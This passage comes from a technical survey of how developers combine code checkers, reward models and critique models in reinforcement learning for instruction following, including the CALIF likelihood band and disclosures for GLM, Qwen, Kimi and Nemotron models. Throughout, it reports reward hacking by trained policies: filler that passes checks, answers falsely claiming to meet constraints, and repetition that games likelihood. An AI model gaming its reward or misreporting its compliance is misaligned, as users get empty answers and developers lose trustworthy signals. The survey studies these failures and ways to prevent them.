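The full reward had the best score on both benchmarks. Adding code to the rubric and overall grade raised the IFEval score by 3.5 points and the IFBench score from 19.3 to 21.3. The reward model alone was almost as good as the full reward for writing, but it did not improve the IFEval score. The checklist experiment showed the same pattern.

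Before training, Weng and colleagues tested the same combinations on RewardBench 2, which measures how well a reward picks the better answer. On its questions about precise instructions, the overall grade scored 61.8 and the rubric, which comes from the same model, scored 54.4. Combining them raised the score to 68.3, a gain of 6.5 points over the overall grade alone, and adding code raised it another 2.7 points to 71.0. In training, code helped more, adding 3.5 points on IFEval, while combining the overall grade and rubric added 1.0.

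Training could produce such a reversal if the rubric score and the overall grade share errors that the policy can learn to exploit, while code has different errors. But the two tests also use different questions, and only one policy was involved. At least for this policy, a test on fixed answers was a poor guide to which source would help most. Similarly, in the checklist study, the reward models that best predicted preferences were not the best at choosing training pairs.

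Weng and colleagues didn't train with code checkers alone, so their table doesn't show what the rubric and overall grade add. They also acknowledge that a fixed formula doesn't resolve severe disagreements between the scores.

### A second signal without a second model

CALIF, which Yoon and colleagues published in October 2026, adds a likelihood bonus to the checkers' reward. When they rewarded likelihood directly, Qwen3-1.7B repeated itself so much that its average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the quality grade of its answers fell from 3.98 to 1.91. CALIF therefore rewards likelihood only within a band.

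Two answers from the untrained policy set the band for each prompt. For the refund prompt, the policy first writes an email to the full prompt, including the constraints, and then one to the request alone. The program computes the average log-probability per token of each email, given only the request. The constrained email's value is the lower bound, ℓ₀, and the unconstrained email's value is the upper bound, ℓ₁. If V is the fraction of constraints that a new answer meets and ℓ is its own average log-probability, the reward is

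$$R = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0, \\ V + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[V > 0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1, \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1. \end{cases}$$

The term **1**[V > 0] is 1 if the answer meets at least one constraint and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.1. If ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, there is no band, and the answer earns V up to ℓ₁ and 0 above it.

Suppose the log-probability bounds are −1.6 and −1.1, and three emails meet both hard constraints. A page of filler at −5 gets a reward of 1, a considerate email at −1.3 gets 1.1, and a repetitive one at −0.5 gets 0. The lower bound is based on the assumption that a good answer to the full prompt should be at least as plausible as what the model wrote before training. The upper bound is based on the assumption that an answer more predictable than an ordinary reply is probably predictable because it repeats itself.

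GRPO magnifies a bonus of 0.1 when the checkers give every answer the same score. If four emails all pass and only one earns the bonus, that email has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If two of the four fail every check, an email of filler that passes without the bonus still has an advantage of +0.90, compared with +1.09 for the considerate email that earns it. The bonus therefore discourages filler mainly once most answers pass. The magnification may also be why Yoon and colleagues could vary α from 0.001 to 1 without losing quality.

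They trained models in the same five settings as in their experiments with checkers alone. The table gives averages on IFBench, with GPT-5.6 Sol grading quality from 1 to 10.

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Checkers alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF prevented the loss of quality but kept only about 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction. Some of the missing gain was probably worthless, since it came partly from answers such as "config". In direct comparisons judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, CALIF's answers beat those of the policies trained on checkers alone 78.1% of the time, counting ties as half. On benchmarks with written criteria, CALIF improved on the untrained policy in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on checkers alone did so in 14.

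Both bounds were necessary. Qwen3-1.7B's quality grade fell to 2.16 without the lower bound, the same as with checkers alone, and to 3.51 without the upper bound. Slightly wider or narrower bands gave similar results to the standard one, so the method doesn't depend on exactly which two answers the policy writes.

Yoon and colleagues also replaced the likelihood band with quality grades from a critique model, either the untrained policy or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. An answer earned the same bonus if it met at least one constraint and its grade was above the critique model's average, a rule similar to Pyatkin and colleagues' gate.

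| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B: constraints | Tülu 3 8B: quality | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: constraints | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood band | 29.78 | 5.23 | 43.33 | 4.95 |
| Untrained policy as judge | 28.11 | 4.64 | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge | 26.89 | 5.43 | 41.00 | 5.32 |

The larger judge gave the best quality for both models, and the likelihood band gave the best constraint satisfaction. The judges had some advantage on quality because they used the same grading prompt as the evaluation. Across all eleven measures, including the benchmarks with written criteria, the likelihood band was best on ten for Tülu 3 and seven for Qwen3-4B. It also needs no judge, only one extra pass of each answer through a copy of the original policy, which developers usually already keep in memory.

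These results suggest that checkers need a second signal to protect quality, but that this signal doesn't have to come from another model. But the likelihood band can't replace a critique model for soft constraints. A fluent email that blames the customer may be about as likely as a considerate one, in which case both would get the same bonus. The band also relies on the untrained policy answering ordinary requests well, because it only keeps new answers close to that standard.

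### Has anyone removed each source in turn?

The table lists the main experiments that trained with a combined reward for instruction following, along with the comparisons that bear on it.

| Experiment | Combined reward | Other rewards tested |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, VERIF | checkers and critique model | each alone |
| Zeng and colleagues | checkers and critique model | each alone, on different prompts |
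| Guo and colleagues, IFDECORATOR | checkers and critique model | no veto for missing the user's intent |
| Pyatkin and colleagues | checkers and reward model | checkers alone |
| Yoon and colleagues | checkers with likelihood or critique model | checkers alone |
| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* | programs and critique model | each alone, reward models alone |
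| Weng and colleagues | checkers and critique model | critique model alone, reward model alone |

None of these experiments trains with checkers, a trained reward model and a critique model together, so none can test the effect of removing each one. Xu and colleagues' mixture of judges could draw on all three, but their comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of any one.

The reward model's contribution is the least certain. Pyatkin and colleagues added one to checkers, which preserved the quality of ordinary answers but lost most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints. The Skywork models did well on writing and chat when used alone. No one has tested whether a reward model would still improve ordinary answers once a critique model also grades their overall quality, as in Weng and colleagues' reward.

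## What have developers of large models disclosed about their own systems?

None of the experiments in the previous section combined all three sources, but at least one company, Zhipu AI, has done so for a model it released. The model's technical report describes the reward in one short paragraph, and other developers' descriptions of their rewards are not much longer.

### Instruction-following training in GLM-4.5

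GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. *GLM-4.5* describes a late phase of training called General RL, part of which targets instruction following. For that part, the developers drew up a taxonomy of 7 major and 151 minor constraint types, such as content requirements and formatting rules, then assembled a set of challenging instructions that covers every type. Deterministic rules, a trained reward model and a critique model supplied the feedback, and the developers used GRPO to update the policy.

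Zhipu's taxonomy of 151 constraint types is much wider than those of IFEval and IFBench, which include only constraints that code can check. Many content requirements can be judged only by reading the response, so Zhipu's team could hardly have covered every type with code checkers alone.

Holistic RL, another part of General RL, also mixes feedback sources, but it aims to improve answers in general. It uses about 5,000 prompts from 139 narrow categories and combines scores from a reward model trained on people's comparisons with scores from a language model that follows a rubric. The rubric depends on whether the prompt has a known correct answer. The people making the comparisons considered instruction following along with safety and factual correctness, so it may be that the same reward model was used for both parts, but Zhipu's team doesn't specify.

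### A rising curve with no baseline

The evidence for the three-part system is a single training curve. The policy's score on SysBench-ISR, which measures the rate at which a model satisfies instructions in system prompts, rises as the reward rises. Zhipu's team reports no clear evidence of reward hacking up to roughly 1,000 steps and calls the system's robustness crucial.

The curve comes from a run without the other General RL tasks, so training on chat or tool use can't explain the rise. It also tracks the score on an outside benchmark, which is better evidence than the reward alone. Tao and colleagues describe a maths run in which a reward model was the only source of reward, and the reward climbed while accuracy collapsed, but that did not happen here.

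But a rising score for following instructions doesn't rule out the kind of hacking that Yoon and colleagues found, where quality fell as constraint satisfaction rose. The curve doesn't include response quality, which Zhipu's team would have needed to track to detect empty answers.

The team also describes reward hacking as "mitigated", which implies a comparison with some other reward. The report shows no run with checkers alone, or with any other single source, so readers can't tell how much hacking the combination prevented. The team also doesn't specify which model produced the curve. They ran their comparisons for reasoning on a smaller experimental model and may have done the same here.

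Anyone trying to reproduce the system would also have to guess several things:

- whether every answer gets all three scores, or each constraint goes to one source
- the weights, thresholds or gates that turn the scores into one reward
- what happens when the sources disagree
- which model writes the critiques, and whether it gives a verdict per constraint or a grade for the whole answer

These choices can change what the policy learns, as in the earlier example, where different rules gave the same four refund emails different advantages.

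Zhipu's team is much more exact about function calls, in which the model sends a request to a tool. In the step-by-step version, the reward is 1 if the format is correct and the call matches the reference in every field, and 0 otherwise. This rule is easy to state because a single comparison covers the whole task.

Zhipu's team also trained separately against language mixing, excessive repetition and formatting mistakes, which often occur in fewer than 1% of outputs. At a rate of 1%, only about 15% of groups of sixteen answers would contain even one such fault, so a penalty would seldom apply. The team therefore collected prompts that are likely to trigger these faults and trained on them with penalties. Similarly, a reward that correctly scores a rare exploit in an instruction-following run will do little to reduce it until the policy produces it more often.

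### Why GLM-5 mixes three sources

*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a successor model, describes a hybrid of rule-based rewards, *outcome reward models* and *generative reward models*. These correspond, in order, to checkers, trained reward models and critique models.

The developers describe strengths and weaknesses of each reward source. Rules are precise and easy to interpret but cover only requirements that can be checked deterministically. Outcome reward models give low-variance signals and make training efficient, but a policy can exploit superficial patterns in them. Generative reward models are harder to exploit this way, but their scores vary more.

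Reducing variance is another reason to keep a trained reward model, though it hasn't come up much in the experiments. A reward model normally gives the same email the same score every time, while a critique model that samples its reasoning may grade one email 7 and then 8. Suppose the critique model's grades, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, have a random error of 0.2. Averaging them with a steady reward-model score halves that error to 0.1, while any real difference that both models detect stays at full size.

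Averaging has the same effect on bias. If the reward model overrates emails with lists by 0.3 and the critique model doesn't, the average overrates them by 0.15. The policy can still raise its reward by adding lists, though a real flaw is now more likely to outweigh the bonus. So the argument supports expecting the mixture to reduce hacking, but not to eliminate it. The developers offer this argument as reasoning, and their account of the reward gives no formula for blending the scores and no comparison with a single source.

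Their stated priorities suggest an order. They divide the goals of General RL into basic correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks, and place instruction following under basic correctness. They call basic correctness a prerequisite for the other two, because even a polished answer can mislead if it misreads the user's intent. A gate would be the natural way to build a prerequisite into a reward, but the developers don't say whether they used one.

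They also added answers written by human experts as examples of style, because they had noticed that training only on model-generated answers tends to produce verbose, formulaic text. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar drift in style, even with ensembles of reward models. Human writing adds information that doesn't come from the models.

### Mixing by answer, by prompt or by teacher

"Hybrid reward" can mean that several sources score the same answer or that different prompts get different sources. In the refund email example, a reward model that scores every answer can give a low score to a page of filler that passes the count checks. If the reward model scores only chat prompts and only the checkers score the refund email, the filler gets full reward.

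The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using different reward methods for different types of question. Rules check maths results given in a set format, and test cases check code. A reward model handles the rest. It compares an answer with a reference where one exists and judges it without one for tasks such as creative writing. To make this model more reliable, the developers trained it on preference data that included the reasoning behind each reward.

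Alibaba's Qwen team lists three kinds of reward in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025): rules, a language model that scores an answer against a reference, and a reward model trained on human preferences. Together they cover more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. The list resembles Zhipu's, but the second kind of reward serves a different purpose. A reference answer helps a judge recognise a correct fact written in an unexpected format, but it helps less with a refund email, because two good emails may share hardly any sentences. The Qwen team names instruction following as a use for rules but doesn't state whether the other kinds of reward also score those answers.

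In their reports, DeepSeek's developers also call rule-based checking resistant to manipulation, and Qwen's write that well-designed rules prevent reward hacking. DeepSeek's examples are maths and programming, where the check covers most of what the user wants. For instruction following, these claims are too strong, as the flower-shop answer showed.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a more elaborate arrangement, in which the developers trained more than ten specialised copies of the model, called *teachers*, after a shared round of reinforcement learning. One teacher specialises in instruction following and factuality. Its training tasks include strict formats, instructions that change mid-conversation and coherence over long conversations. Either a program or a language model judges the results. The developers also mixed in data for training on human preferences "to avoid behavioral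 collapse and overfitting to training environments". The experiments with checkers alone would suggest this remedy, although NVIDIA's team appears to apply it to separate prompts. Olmo 3's developers also rewarded chat quality on separate prompts, and that didn't prevent the quality loss described earlier.

The teachers then train a single student model. The student writes an answer, and the teacher for that kind of prompt scores each token by roughly

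$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t),$$

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far. If the student gives a third use of "invoice" a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.02, that token gets an advantage of −2.3. Sentences on which the two models agree get almost none. Standard GRPO would have lowered the probability of the whole email. The teachers never vote on the same prompt, so nobody needs a formula for adding their scores, but any bad habit that a teacher learned from its own reward can pass to the student.

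### Can policies outgrow their reward models?

NVIDIA's team reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model is smaller or weaker. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that larger policies were no more prone to over-optimisation than smaller ones. Each finding could be right for its own conditions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton worked with much earlier models in a controlled setting, whereas NVIDIA's statement comes from production training and includes no measurements.

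*Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that a reward model that reasons before scoring reduced this hacking but left substantial failures. In response, the developers built the reward model from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself, as it was before reinforcement learning. The reward model reads a conversation and two candidate answers, then scores and ranks the answers. If given written principles, it judges the answers on each principle before judging them overall. Only the overall scores are used in the reward.

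This model is both a trained reward model and a critique model, so a developer who uses it has fewer independent sources than the two names imply. It also has the same origins as the policy, so it may share some of the policy's errors. But changing a principle takes much less work than collecting new comparisons. After each round of training, NVIDIA's team tested the policy on internal chat benchmarks and chose the next round's data based on the weaknesses they found.

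### Judges that look for false claims

To train Kimi K2, released in 2025, Moonshot AI used code to check constraints such as length and a language model to judge those that need interpretation. A third check looked for answers that claim to follow the instructions but don't, an exploit that also appeared in the training runs for *AdvancedIF*. This check protects the language model from being misled by such claims, rather than measuring another quality of the answer.

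For open-ended requests, Kimi K2 judged its own answers by comparing them in pairs against several rubrics, including some written to discourage reward hacking. Pairwise comparison prevents the collapse that Dash and colleagues saw, in which the judge always said yes, because the judge has to rank one answer below the other. Moonshot also kept training the judge on prompts with checkable results, so some of its training signal didn't depend on its own judgments.

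*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes generative reward models used "on top of verified reward signals" for chat, coding, search and documents. These models give fine-grained scores for qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and strict instruction following. The developers use several alternative rubrics so that the policy can't adapt to just one. They don't specify how they combine the scores with the verified rewards, or whether a high score can make up for a failed check.

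Their update rule subtracts the group's mean reward but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Four emails with grades of 0.80, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79 would get advantages of at most 0.01, while GRPO would scale the same differences up to 1.41. Noise in the judge's grades therefore has less effect when the answers are about equally good.

*Kimi K2.5* also gives one combination rule in full, for keeping reasoning short. In half of the training phases, the reward is

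$$\tilde r(x, y_i) = r(x, y_i) \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\,\bar r(x) < \lambda \ \text{ or } \ |y_i| \le \mathrm{budget}(x)\,\big],$$

where r̄(x) is the average reward for the problem, λ is a threshold and |y<sub>i</sub>| is the length of the answer. An answer over the budget earns 0, but only once the policy solves that problem often enough. In the other half, length doesn't affect this reward. The alternation prevents the policy from becoming dependent on short reasoning. On the model Kimi K2 Thinking, the method cut output by 25–30% with little effect on performance.

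A similar gate could help with the 131-word refund email. Training would not penalize the extra eleven words until most of the policy's emails were good. However, Moonshot's team used the gate to save compute, not to enforce limits set by users.

### The disclosed designs compared

The table covers what each developer discloses when describing the reward. The last column leaves out the finished model's benchmark scores because they reflect all of its training.

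| Model | Date | Sources of reward | Combination rule | Evidence about the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | December 2024 | rules, reward model | one or the other, by type of question | reasons only |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | May 2025 | rules, model with a reference answer, reward model | undisclosed | reasons only |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | code, language-model judge, check for false claims | undisclosed | reasons only |
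| *GLM-4.5* | August 2025 | rules, reward model, critique model | undisclosed | one training curve |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | checkers; a language model on separate chat prompts | every check must pass | scores during training, public checkpoints |
| *GLM-5* | February 2026 | rules, outcome reward models, generative reward models | undisclosed | reasons only |
| *Kimi K2.5* | February 2026 | verified rewards, generative reward models | undisclosed, apart from the length gate | reasons only, apart from the length gate |
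| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | June 2026 | programs or language-model judges, preference data | separate teachers for each domain | IFBench after each stage |

The reports are good evidence that developers can run mixed rewards at very large scale. Several teams adopted them separately, which suggests that practitioners find a single source of reward inadequate. But the teams could all have copied a reasonable idea without testing it, and companies have little reason to publish designs that failed.

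NVIDIA's stage-by-stage scores come closest to isolating the effect of the reward. On IFBench, the model scored 62.3 after supervised training and 78.4 after the shared round of reinforcement learning. The specialised teacher reached 83.0 and the final student 81.7. Most of the gain came before the specialised training, in a round that also covered maths, code, search, safety and chat. The scores don't separate the contributions of programs, judges and the other tasks. They also measure only how well the model follows constraints, so they can't show whether the preference data protected answer quality.

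Distillation makes the scores of finished models even harder to interpret. The Qwen team put its 32- and 235-billion-parameter models through all four training stages, including General RL, and trained the smaller models to imitate them. In thinking mode, the two large models scored 85.0 and 83.4 on IFEval, while two of the smaller models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, scored 85.4 and 86.5. A model can thus match its teachers' scores without training on the mixed reward itself, so a high score is weak evidence about the reward its developers describe.

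Olmo 3 has one of the simplest instruction-following rewards in the table. Outsiders know the most about its effects because the Allen Institute released the checkpoints that Yoon and colleagues compared.
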